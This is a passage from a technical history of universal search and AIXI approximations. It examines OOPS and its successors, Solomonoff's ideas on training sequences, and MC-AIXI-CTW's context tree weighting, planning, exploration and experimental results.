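Other changes made the claims stronger. In the preprint, Schmidhuber conceded that OOPS loses its theoretical foundation "and becomes a heuristic method" in an environment that cannot be reset. In the journal article, it loses only "parts" of that foundation. He also suggested in the preprint that large computer networks "should" bring a billionfold speedup well before the 30 years he allowed for ordinary computers. In the article, he changed "should" to "will" and added that the fastest machines of 2004 should solve all 60 tasks in a few seconds instead of four days.

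That estimate is plausible for the search but not for running the solutions. The 30-disk puzzle alone took nearly five hours on Schmidhuber's PC, and a program has to carry out its moves in order. Supercomputers of the time got most of their speed from running thousands of processors in parallel, which helps to test many programs at once but does little to shorten one long run.

His forecast for the 20-disk puzzle fits the arithmetic better. With 73 equally likely instructions, the seven-token solver has a probability of about 10<sup>−13</sup>, and it needs about 30 million steps for 20 disks. The search would therefore take roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> steps, or two days on a machine a billion times faster than his. The forecast, which was for the early 2030s, assumed that computers would keep getting a thousand times faster every decade for the same money. None of the later projects described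 below attempted the run.

### What the successors used

The only early project that applied OOPS itself was Schmidhuber's work with Viktor Zhumatiy and Matteo Gagliolo, under way in 2004, on planning the movements of a simulated snake robot. A simulation can be reset exactly, as OOPS requires. But robot tasks pose a problem that the Hanoi puzzle doesn't, because an action such as stretching an arm until a sensor detects contact takes far longer than an arithmetic instruction. OOPS counts both toward the same time limit, so the designer has to balance "thinking" instructions against "action" instructions.

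Around 2010, Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, returned to plain Levin search with a much smaller language that no longer had to express every possible program. In their case study, the language contained little more than two existing solvers for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. One solver was fast but never stopped on a formula with no solution, while the other was slower but could handle formulas with or without one.

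The fast solver also depended on random choices, so the search ran it with many random seeds. A third of the time went to the slower solver, a third to the fast solver's first seed, and the rest to all the other seeds. This split meant the combination could take at most three times as long as the better solver. Schaul and Schmidhuber tested the combination on 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable, and found it a robust way to combine the two solvers.

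Spreading time over seeds can also reduce the average. Suppose a solver takes one second in half its runs and 1,000 seconds in the rest. It averages about 500 seconds, but by Schaul and Schmidhuber's analysis the search over seeds would average about 12. The result is practical and has an inherited guarantee. Its constant is small because other researchers had already written the solvers, leaving the search almost nothing to discover. Schaul and Schmidhuber left the reuse of earlier solutions, which OOPS does, to future work.

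In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) kept a general programming language, Scheme, and tried to have his system learn from one task to the next. The system ran Levin search on Scheme programs, with a probability for each grammar rule. After every solution, it raised the probabilities of the rules used and made the solution available for later programs to call. It worked through a growing set of examples for each task, much as OOPS did, but it had its own update rules and did not use OOPS's search.

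| Task | Programs tried |
|---|---|
| Square a number | 25,806 |
| Add two numbers | 32,222 |
| Logical "nand" | 8,413,333 |
| Logical "nor", the next task | 427,582 |
| Fourth power | 25,056 |
| Factorial | stopped after more than a day |

The drop from "nand" to "nor" is about twentyfold, but the two functions are closely related. The fourth-power program is a clear case of reuse because it calls the squaring program twice. In the same round of the search, the share of candidate programs that caused an error also fell, from 97% in an early task to 88% in the last.

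The failure on factorials is the most useful result for judging OOPS. The factorial function is a simple recursion that counts down to zero, the form that Schmidhuber had built into *defnp* and *calltp*. In Scheme, a program must include the test for zero, the subtraction and the call to itself. Özkural's system found a program that fitted the first four values, but it was still searching for one that fitted the fifth when he stopped it.

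Schmidhuber turned to another limitation of OOPS, its dependence on a teacher to choose the tasks. In PowerPlay, which he proposed in 2011, the learner searches for a new task together with a change to itself that solves it, and must show that it can still solve the old ones. The first experiments used recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops, instead of a Forth-like language. *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) then proposed training a single recurrent network on one task after another without loss of earlier skills. OOPS protected earlier skills automatically because nothing could overwrite a frozen program, but a network that uses the same connections for many tasks lacks this protection.

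### Solomonoff on training sequences

Ray Solomonoff had been designing a similar system since the 1980s. He spoke at the 2002 workshop and described his plans in a 2003 report, *Progress in Incremental Machine Learning*. In a later update of that report, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he called OOPS "similar in several ways" to his own design, but saw its weakness in how it updated probabilities. He said it used Laplace's rule, which makes an instruction's probability proportional to its number of past uses plus one, regardless of what comes before it.

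This is only roughly right. OOPS keeps no such count from task to task, and *boostq* adds 73 to an instruction's count where Laplace's rule would add one. But Solomonoff was right about context, since in the Hanoi run *boostq* made *calltp* more likely everywhere, including places where that instruction made no sense.

Solomonoff preferred methods from data compression, which predict each symbol from the ones just before it. If a solution takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, Levin search needs more than 300 years to find it. If earlier solutions let the system describe it in half as many bits, its probability rises to 10<sup>−8</sup> and the search takes less than two minutes. Solomonoff thought descriptions could realistically become two or three times shorter, but only if the system had a long series of solved problems to learn from. When OOPS started on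 the Hanoi puzzle, it had only one general solution to learn from, which was five tokens long.

The series of problems therefore mattered as much as the update rule, and he called designing the series "a crucial and challenging problem". He measured each step by its "conceptual jump size", the time needed to test a known solution divided by the probability the machine currently assigns to it. A teacher can calculate this in advance and add an easier problem if the jump is too large. To design a series, the teacher can start from a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into simpler functions, and set a problem for each. Schmidhuber did something similar when he added the 1<sup>n</sup>2<sup>n</sup> tasks after a week of failure.

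Solomonoff's main test of a training series was whether the machine could then solve many problems outside it. Schmidhuber's experiment used two families of tasks and did not try a third, so it provides no evidence on this point. Solomonoff also warned against giving hard problems to poorly trained machines, since success would be "more a tribute to progress in hardware design" than to machine learning. The 20-disk forecast describes such a plan, because it includes no easier tasks.

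The remaining choice was the reference machine, or programming language. Solomonoff considered this choice unavoidably subjective and a proper place for prior knowledge. But he called adding functions to the language by hand during training "Brain Surgery", and wanted to avoid it where a hint or an easier problem would do. Schmidhuber had put his recursion instructions into the language before training began.

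### The Hanoi puzzle in four tokens

A recent online reimplementation, cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, shows how much the language can contribute. It has four instructions:

- M moves a disk from the source peg to the destination.
- SD swaps the labels of the destination and the spare peg.
- SA swaps the labels of the source and the spare peg.
- C runs the program that solved the previous task, then restores the labels to what they were before the call.

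On the 3-disk puzzle, the search found *SD C SD M SA C* after testing 3,232 candidates in 11.8 milliseconds. This is the usual recursive solution, except that C calls the previous solver where a recursive procedure would call itself. The same six tokens work for every larger puzzle because C then refers to the solver for one disk fewer.

This language has only 5,460 programs of up to six tokens, and trying them all in any order would take a fraction of a second. In Schmidhuber's language, the search for a 3-disk solver took more than a day and a half, over ten million times as long, even with help from an earlier solution. The new search is faster because it has fewer candidates to test. Six tokens from a set of four amount to 12 bits, compared with 43 bits for seven tokens from a set of 73. Faster hardware does not explain the difference, since the new program, written in Python, tested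 about 270,000 candidates per second on a laptop, and OOPS, written in C, had tested about as many prefixes per second on its 1.5 GHz PC.

The reimplementation also leaves out most of what distinguished OOPS. Its programs cannot change the search probabilities. It tries the last solution unchanged and then new programs in order of length, instead of dividing its time between extensions and fresh programs. The language has no loops, so every program stops and the search does not need to allocate running time among them, which is the subject of the optimality theorem. cybertronai ran the solver on up to 15 disks and stated that the original could solve 30 "in principle", although Schmidhuber had already run it on 30.

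Reusing stored solutions makes a difference here, but a smaller one than cybertronai suggests. Without reuse, 15 tokens are enough to solve 3 disks: *M SD M SA M SA SD M SA SD M SD M SA M*. Searching all programs of that length at the same speed would take a little over an hour. Cybertronai's estimate is about 21 tokens, which would put the puzzle out of reach. With 4 disks, a program without reuse needs at least 29 tokens, for 15 moves and at least one swap between consecutive moves, and the search would take tens of thousands of years. Stored solutions are therefore essential from the fourth disk on, given a language in which a single token means "solve the previous task".

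### Why the line stayed small

Schmidhuber and Schaul wrote that a "potentially huge constant slowdown factor" had kept Levin search from being used much. Their remedy was to add domain knowledge, but they described the resulting trade-off between the generality of the language and the speed of the search as unresolvable. In 2004 Schmidhuber had hoped to find compact sets of instructions with broad practical use, perhaps based on the operations of neural networks. His group later had more success evolving compressed descriptions of neural networks. One of these networks had over a million weights and drove a simulated car from video images.

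Solomonoff and Özkural put more of the blame on training. Özkural doubted that faster processors alone would let his system find the programs it needed to improve itself, and thought it would also need "a huge training sequence that approaches those programs very closely". In either account, somebody has to supply most of the solution, as instructions or as a series of carefully graded tasks, and for a puzzle like the Towers of Hanoi this is more work than writing the solver by hand.

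The later searches were also smaller. OOPS tested 94 billion prefixes in 2002, while the largest count Özkural reported for a solved task was 8.4 million programs, and the four-token version needed a few thousand. With 73 equally likely instructions, each extra token makes the search 73 times larger, so even a thousandfold gain in computing speed lets a search of the same duration reach programs less than two tokens longer.

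## How AIXI was turned into a program, 2006–2011

A program based on AIXI needs substitutes for the sum over all programs and the search through all futures. The earliest working version made the learning problem small enough that exact planning a few steps ahead was feasible.

### AIXI in two-by-two games

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, published in 2006, Poland and Hutter (2005) had a small version of AIXI play five 2 × 2 matrix games repeatedly. In these games, two players simultaneously choose between two actions, and a table gives each player's reward for each of the four outcomes. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, but cooperating earns more over many rounds against an opponent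 who reciprocates.

The model class contained only opponents whose next move depends on the last move of each player. Four probabilities describe such an opponent completely, one for each outcome of the previous round. Poland and Hutter gave all values of these probabilities equal prior weight. The class contains infinitely many opponents, but their weighted average reduces to Laplace's rule. Under this rule, the predicted probability of a move is one more than the number of times the opponent has made it in the given situation, divided by two more than the number of times the situation has come up. If the opponent has cooperated on all three occasions after mutual cooperation, the predicted probability of cooperation is 4/5.

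Because predictions took so little computation, the agent could plan by checking every combination of its own and its opponent's moves over the next eight rounds, a total of 4<sup>8</sup> or 65,536 paths. An agent that always looks eight rounds ahead may start a plan and abandon it a round later, because it then considers one more round. Poland and Hutter therefore preferred a version that looked eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two before starting again at eight, and this version did better throughout.

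The agent learned quickly, usually within a run of 100 rounds. It defected against an opponent that moved at random and cooperated with "tit for tat", a strategy that copies the other player's last move. It also learned to cooperate with a stricter opponent that required two cooperative moves in a row, but never with one that required three.

The agent's eight-round lookahead was long enough for cooperation to earn more than defection. Three rounds of unrewarded cooperation followed by five rounds at 3 points earn 15, while eight rounds of mutual defection earn 8. But the agent did not know its opponent, and it considered it unlikely that three cooperative moves would be rewarded. The search has to include enough later rounds for the potential gains from testing such an unlikely possibility to outweigh the probable loss. Poland and Hutter explain that the search needed grows exponentially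 with the length of the sequence to be tried. In another game, Stag Hunt, where defecting scores relatively well, the agent failed even against the opponent that required two cooperative moves, until Poland and Hutter increased the lookahead from eight rounds to nine.

They had already helped the agent explore. It did not know the reward table at the start, and they included a loss of −16, equivalent to a huge reward, among the payoffs it considered possible. No game contained such a payoff, but the prospect of finding one made the agent try untested outcomes.

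Poland and Hutter compared the agent with another learner, Follow or Explore, which chooses among 16 fixed rules of play and must sometimes try one at random, at a decreasing rate. It needed thousands of rounds where the AIXI version needed dozens, but it did learn to cooperate with the opponent who required three cooperative moves. Hutter wrote in his 2012 overview that the experiments confirmed AIXI's theoretical optimality "as far as limited experiments are able to do so". That is a generous reading, because the theorem is about an agent that plans to the end of its life, and results from an agent that plans eight rounds ahead cannot contradict it and do little to support it.

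### Sampling from the universal class

*A computational approximation to the AIXI model* (Pankov, 2008) proposed an alternative, which was to keep all programs in the model class and sample from them. Solomonoff's prior is the chance of writing a program by coin tosses, so a large enough sample of programs generated this way approximates the whole mixture. But only programs that reproduce the agent's entire history count. If the shortest of these has 40 bits, plain coin tossing may need about a trillion attempts to find one, and some of the programs it generates will never stop. Pankov intended his method for agents with limited computing power that plan over very different time scales. Hutter's overview describes the proposal in one sentence and mentions no results.

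In *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, Di Franco (2010) replaced programs with recurrent neural networks, which can in principle carry out any computation and always produce an output on time. The prior favours networks whose weights need few bits of precision. Di Franco suggested a sample size that doubles with every additional parameter, so a network with 40 parameters would need a trillion samples. The paper describes the algorithm and leaves experiments to a second part.

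### Replacing programs with suffix trees

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced the universal class with one that was still large but over which a computer could calculate the Bayesian mixture exactly. They took this class from context tree weighting, a data compression method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. They combined the method with a sampling method for planning to build the agent MC-AIXI-CTW, which they developed further in a longer 2011 paper.

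The method treats the agent's whole history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each hypothesis is a prediction suffix tree. To use one, start at the root and follow the branch for the last bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and continue until you reach a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Veness and colleagues give the example of a tree with three leaves:

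- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last two bits were 1 and then 0, the probability is 0.3.
- If the last two bits were both 0, the probability is 0.5.

After the string 1110, this tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3.

The agent has to learn both the probabilities in the leaves and the shape of the tree. For the probabilities it uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a leaf has so far seen a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

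$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

A new leaf starts with a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1. This rises to 3/4 after a single 1 and to 5/6 after two. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem with a prior that gives slightly more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1.

For the shape, the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. The prior weight of a tree is 2<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ is the number of nodes in the tree, leaving out any leaves at the maximum depth. With D = 3, the three-leaf tree has five nodes and a weight of 1/32. In AIXI's formula, the sum over programs on the far right then becomes

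$$\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:m}\mid M,a_{1:m})$$

where M is a tree, or in the 2011 version a set of trees, x stands for the perceptions and a for the actions.

### A worked example

Suppose D = 1, so there are only two trees, each with a prior weight of 1/2. One uses no context, and the other uses the previous bit as context. After an initial 0, the agent sees 101010. The table shows the probability each tree assigns to each bit as it arrives.

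| New bit | Previous bit | No context | One bit of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5/12 | 5/6 |
| All six | | 5/1024 | 25/256 |

The tree without context counts three zeros and three ones and models the data as coin tosses. The other tree keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, and in each case the next bit has been the same all three times. This tree assigns the data a probability 20 times as high as the tree without context does. Since both trees started with equal weight, the mixture now gives a weight of 20/21 to the tree with context and 1/21 to the tree without.

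The last bit was 0. The tree with context has seen three ones and no zeros after a 0, so it predicts a 1 with probability 7/8. The other predicts 1/2. The mixture's forecast is

$$\tfrac{20}{21}\cdot\tfrac78+\tfrac1{21}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac67$$

Six bits were enough for the agent to find the pattern, and nobody had to tell it how much context to use.

### Averaging over more trees than anyone could list

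This calculation visits every tree separately, which soon becomes impossible as the maximum depth grows. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Veness and colleagues used a maximum depth of 96 for most of their problems, and the number of trees within that limit has about 10<sup>28</sup> digits.

Context tree weighting avoids the list by storing all the counts in one large tree, which contains every smaller tree. Each node n keeps the number of zeros and ones seen in its context, along with a weighted probability P<sub>w</sub>. At the maximum depth this is simply the KT probability of the bits seen there. Everywhere else it is

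$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}(a_n,b_n)+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split it into branches n0 and n1. Multiplying out the products gives one term for every possible tree, weighted by its prior, so the value at the root is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the data.

In the example, each of the two branches has a KT probability of 5/16, so the root's value is half of 5/1024 plus half of 25/256, or 105/2048. If the next bit were a 1, the root's value would fall to 90/2048. Dividing 90/2048 by 105/2048 gives 6/7 again. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so with a depth of 96 the program updates the entire mixture by updating 97 nodes.

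Two changes adapt this method to an agent. First, because the agent chooses its actions and doesn't need to predict them, the program adds them to the context without counting them. This lets the trees learn how perceptions depend on actions. The second change, made in 2011, replaced the 2010 program's single tree with a separate tree for each bit of the perception. With a single tree, whether the next bit belonged to an observation or a reward had to be inferred from the context. In the later version, each tree's context also includes the earlier bits of the same perception.

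The largest test problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent cannot see the whole maze. Each cycle takes 2 bits for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward, so the agent has 24 trees, one for each observation and reward bit. A context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles, so earlier events have no direct effect on the agent's predictions.

The new class is enormous, but its prior measures simplicity differently from Solomonoff's. Suppose actions and perceptions are one bit each, and the environment repeats whatever the agent did five cycles earlier. A very short program can do this, but a suffix tree has to branch on the ten more recent bits before it reaches the relevant one, which takes 2,048 leaves and 4,095 nodes. The tree's prior weight is 2<sup>−4095</sup>, and the agent must learn the same rule separately in each of the 2,048 contexts. Trees of bounded depth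 cannot count or keep a running total over long periods. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent will do badly wherever such trees predict badly, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound.

### Planning by sampling

Exact planning is infeasible even with these simplified predictions. In Pac-Man, the agent looked four cycles ahead at 26 bits per cycle, which gives 2<sup>104</sup> possible paths, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>. A computer that checked a billion paths per second would need over 600 trillion years to choose one move. None of these paths can be ruled out in advance, because the mixture gives every sequence of bits some probability.

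Veness and colleagues instead adapted UCT, a search method that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and that soon proved successful in programs for the board game Go. UCT needs a simulator that generates the next state of the game. The adapted version, ρUCT, uses the agent's history in place of a state and draws the next perception from the agent's own learned model. It builds a search tree, separate from the context trees, by repeating four phases:

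1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, follow the tree built so far. Choose actions by a scoring rule and draw perceptions at random from the model.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new node.
3. **Simulation.** Continue from there with random actions and perceptions drawn from the model, until the planning horizon.
4. **Backpropagation.** Update the average reward stored at every node along the path.

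When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It can stop the search at any point and still choose an action.

The scoring rule in the first phase decides where the search spends its time. It tries every action once, and after that picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here h is the history at that node, V̂ is the average reward found so far, and T counts visits. Dividing by m(β − α), the number of remaining steps times the range of possible rewards, puts the average on a scale of fixed length. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size. Suppose C = 1 and the search has passed through a node 100 times. One action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 visits and scores about 0.83. Another has a scaled average of 0.5 after 10 visits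 and scores about 1.18, so the search tries it next. As its visits add up, the bonus shrinks, and the search returns to the first action unless the second proves better.

Each simulated perception updates the context trees just as a real one would, so the search can account for what the agent would learn along the way. Afterwards the program reverses these updates one by one, because copying all the trees for every simulation would take too long. OOPS restores memory in a similar way after testing a prefix.

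While learning, the agent ran 500 simulations per decision. In Pac-Man, these simulations sample a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>104</sup> paths. That can be enough if the model has learned to assign fairly high probabilities to what will happen next, because the simulations then keep returning to the same few perceptions and the search tree grows deep. If almost every simulation produces a new perception, the search hardly gets past the first action, and its estimates depend mostly on random play.

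### Which guarantees survive

With unlimited simulations and a suitable C, ρUCT converges on the best plan up to the chosen horizon according to the mixture of suffix trees. More computing time therefore does not bring the agent closer to AIXI.

Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit-computable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's action, however long it runs. The 2011 paper's description of AIXI as "only asymptotically computable" suggests otherwise. The predictions AIXI uses are limit-computable, but one obstacle is choosing the best action, because when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values can keep switching order forever. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best is limit-computable.

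The prediction guarantee for Bayesian mixtures also applies to MC-AIXI-CTW, with the class of suffix trees in place of all programs. If a set of suffix trees within the depth limit describes the environment exactly, the agent's total squared prediction error grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks to zero. This is a weaker guarantee than AIXI has, since AIXI's total error stays below a fixed limit. The bound is weaker because MC-AIXI-CTW has to estimate the probabilities in the leaves, which it can always refine further, and the error this adds rises with the number of leaves.

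In practice the condition requires a stationary environment with a finite memory, meaning that the next perception depends only on the current action and a fixed number of recent cycles, by a rule that never changes. Not all the test problems meet this condition. In one called Tiger, the agent has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger by listening, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. If it listens 30 times in a row, the first report is as informative as the last, but the agent's context holds fewer than nine cycles. The loss is small here, because a few reports that agree are enough to choose a door. But the theorem does not strictly apply, so the agent's performance on this problem has to be shown by experiment.

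A second theorem in the 2011 paper shows that, under the same condition, the agent's estimates of the reward a fixed policy will bring converge on the true values as the agent follows that policy. The policy may still be poor, because the agent, like AIXI, can remain wrong about the alternatives.

The strongest claim is that the agent is self-optimizing, meaning that in the long run it does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. This also requires the environment to be ergodic, so that no mistake is permanent. Veness and colleagues prove the result for a countable set of environments, one that could be written out as an endless list. But the KT estimator averages over every probability between 0 and 1, and no list can contain them all. They admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous" here. They suggest replacing the estimator with a fine grid of probabilities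 that behaves almost identically, and they leave the continuous case to future research. Poland and Hutter had already stated such a result for their own continuous class of opponents, but they gave only an intuitive reason for it.

A larger problem is that the theorem would not apply to the Pac-Man agent even with a fully rigorous proof. The theorem assumes an agent that has a long life and, in every cycle, plans exactly to the end of it. The Pac-Man agent planned four cycles ahead from a few hundred samples.

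### Why the agent had to explore at random

AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because a plan's value already includes the expected gain from discovering better ways to act. ρUCT inherits this property in principle, since its simulations include what the agent would learn. But exploration usually means giving up some reward now for gains that arrive over a long time.

Suppose an experiment loses an agent one point and has an even chance of revealing a method that earns an extra 0.2 points in every later cycle. The expected gain is 0.1 points per cycle, which makes up for the lost point after 10 cycles and comes to about 100 points over 1,000 cycles. An agent that looks only four cycles ahead will never try the experiment, however accurate its model. Poland and Hutter had met the same problem with an agent that looked eight cycles ahead, and had offered it an imaginary reward to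 get around the problem.

Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random some of the time instead. In cycle t, it ignores the search and picks a random action with probability εγ<sup>t</sup>, where the designer chooses ε and γ for each problem. For Pac-Man they used ε = 0.9999 and γ = 0.99999, so nearly every action was random at first. The share fell to half after about 69,000 cycles and to 8% after 250,000. Even if the agent ran forever, this schedule would produce only about 100,000 random actions in total, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will eventually correct every mistaken belief about actions it has stopped taking.

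Many reinforcement learning programs use exploration schedules like this one, including the two that Veness and colleagues compared with their agent. They name the need for a schedule and the restricted model class as the two main limitations of their approach. The schedule is needed because a full Bayesian solution is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short. While the agent is exploring, a random number generator and a hand-tuned schedule determine its actions, and AIXI's definition and theorems don't apply to those actions.

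## What the AIXI approximation achieved and how it was received

Few of AIXI's theorems apply to MC-AIXI-CTW, so the case for the program rests mainly on experiments. In the 2011 article, Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems, most of them from earlier research on agents that see only part of their environment. The agent started each problem without knowing the rules and had to learn from experience what its actions did.

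| Problem | Task | Lookahead in cycles | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | find the goal in a row of four cells | 10 | 90 |
| Cheese Maze | find the cheese in a small maze | 8 | 10,000 |
| Tiger | open the door that does not hide the tiger | 5 | 9,900 |
| Extended Tiger | the same, but stand up before opening a door | 4 | 99,000 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | reach one corner of a grid | 12 | 9,000 |
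| Tic-tac-toe | beat an opponent who moves at random | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | exploit a habit of the opponent | 4 | 100,000 |
| Kuhn poker | play a three-card poker game against an optimal opponent | 2 | 9,900 |
| Pac-Man | eat the food and avoid four ghosts | 4 | 100,000 |

The last column gives the approximate number of random actions the agent would take if it ran forever, derived from the exploration schedule for each problem.

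The problems are small, but several are hard to learn. In the 1d-maze and the 4 × 4 Grid, every observation is the same, so the agent can only work out its position from its past moves and rewards. In the Cheese Maze, different squares can look identical. In Tiger, what the agent hears is sometimes wrong. In a 2009 draft of the article, Veness and colleagues wrote that many of these problems had been challenging in the mid-1990s but were by then easy for a planner that knows the environment. Their agent had to learn the environment as well as plan.

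### Settings and rivals

The same program ran on every problem, but its designers chose the lookahead, the exploration schedule and the context length (32 to 96 bits) separately for each. Some of these choices fit the problem closely. In Extended Tiger, for example, the lookahead was four cycles, just enough to listen twice, stand up and open a door.

Veness and colleagues describe the context and lookahead lengths as compromises made to save computing time. On faster hardware they would have preferred larger values, which would make the agent more capable. The exploration schedule is different, because a designer with more computing power still would not know whether a problem needs 90 random actions or a million.

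In each experiment, the agent explored while it built its model. At various points, the experimenters switched exploration off and recorded the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. This is a reasonable measure of what the agent has learned, but AIXI's objective is total reward over its whole life, including the time it spends learning. In tic-tac-toe, about 61% of the agent's moves were still random after 500,000 cycles, and the main results don't count the reward it lost through those random moves.

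The two rival algorithms also learn from their history without knowing the rules. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in 1996, sorts histories into a small number of states and splits a state when a statistical test indicates that this would improve its predictions of reward. Active-LZ, which Vivek Farias and three colleagues published in 2010, builds its model with a method from the Lempel–Ziv family of compression algorithms, the family used in zip files.

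MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both rivals on every problem where they were compared. U-Tree did well on most problems but ran slowly. No public version of it existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned its exploration and learning rates for each problem to make the comparison fair. It could complete only 50,000 cycles in two days, so some of its results are missing from the longer comparisons.

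Active-LZ improved steadily but learned much more slowly than the other two. In the 2010 conference paper, Veness and colleagues reported that their agent played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while the published results for Active-LZ were still short of the optimum after 100 million. Active-LZ has a proof that it eventually becomes optimal if the next perception depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles. U-Tree has no such proof and can get permanently stuck with a poor set of states. On these problems, a proof of eventual optimality was a poor guide to which algorithm would learn quickly.

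### How much experience the agent needed

The 2010 paper lists what the agent needed for optimal play on six of the problems:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | 50,000 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Tiger | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10.8 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 5,000 | 8.4 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.8 |
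| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

The 2011 article reports near-optimal play on eight of the nine problems tested. The exception was Pac-Man, whose best possible score is unknown. The four-cell maze took 5,000 cycles, while tic-tac-toe again took 500,000 and Kuhn poker again took 5 million. Tiger needed 10.6 seconds of search per move, so a single evaluation over 5,000 cycles would take almost 15 hours. For Extended Tiger, the 2009 draft reported a minimum of about 10,000 simulations per decision, using a model learned from 50,000 random actions.

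The agent makes at most five moves in a game of tic-tac-toe, so 500,000 cycles are at least 100,000 games against an opponent who plays at random. Much of the difficulty was learning not to choose a full square, which loses the game at once. The suffix trees have no built-in representation of a board, and the agent cannot apply what it learns about a full square in one corner to the other eight squares.

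In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives one of three cards, and can bet one more chip. The agent plays second, so its situation depends only on its card and whether the opponent has bet. With two possible actions in each of these six situations, there are 64 fixed strategies, and a simple program could try each one about 78,000 times in 5 million rounds. But its programmer would have to know that earlier rounds are irrelevant against this opponent, which the agent had to discover from its data. Playing well also earns little, at most 1/18 of a chip per round. In 2010, Veness and colleagues called this result their most impressive because the agent knew neither the rules nor the opponent's strategy.

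The agent's progress was uneven. In Tiger, it first refused to open either door, and later learned to listen several times and to keep listening when the reports disagreed. In Extended Tiger, its score fell after about 5,000 cycles and then rose sharply. According to the 2009 draft, when its score fell the agent was no longer reluctant to open doors but did not yet understand the problem well enough to choose the right one.

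### What the tree search contributed

In an ablation in the 2011 article, Veness and colleagues tested how much the agent's planning mattered by replacing its tree search with one-step rollouts. For each available action, the agent simulated many futures that began with that action and continued with random ones, and it took the action with the highest average reward. This method uses the same learned model but cannot plan a sequence of actions.

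The change made little difference on six of the eight problems, but the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97 on Extended Tiger and from 0.25 to 0.20 on biased rock-paper-scissors.

In the original version of the Tiger problem, opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening gives a report that is correct 85% of the time. After one report, opening the indicated door has an expected value of −6.5, so listening again is better. After two matching reports, the probability that they are correct rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so opening the door is better. An agent can make both decisions by comparing immediate rewards, and random actions afterwards affect every option equally.

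In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up before it can open a door, and the gold is worth 30 points. Standing up is only worthwhile if the agent then opens the right door. A simulation that continues at random is equally likely to open either door, for an average of −35 points regardless of what the agent has heard. This gives the one-step planner a reason to stay seated and listen. Listening forever earns −1 per cycle, almost exactly the score the planner got.

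The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best response is to play scissors whenever the opponent's next move is unpredictable. Scissors then wins, draws and loses equally often, but after each loss the opponent repeats rock, which the agent can beat with paper. This strategy averages 0.25 points per round, and the full agent achieved that score. A planner that evaluates each move as if its later moves were random gives scissors no higher value than rock or paper, but it scored 0.20, so it must still have played scissors often.

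Veness and colleagues attributed the small differences elsewhere to their modest test problems, on which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. That explanation is fair, but it limits what the experiments can show about AIXI, since they mostly test learning rather than planning. The article has no matching ablation for learning, such as a run that keeps the same search but replaces the mixture with a single suffix tree of fixed shape. The comparisons with U-Tree and Active-LZ can't isolate the effect of learning, because those algorithms differ from MC-AIXI-CTW in both learning and planning.

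The ablation also casts doubt on the 2010 explanation by Veness and colleagues that Tiger needed more search because it included a planning component. Since one-step rollouts did about as well on Tiger, the agent probably needed the extra simulations to get reliable averages when a rare outcome carries a 100-point penalty.

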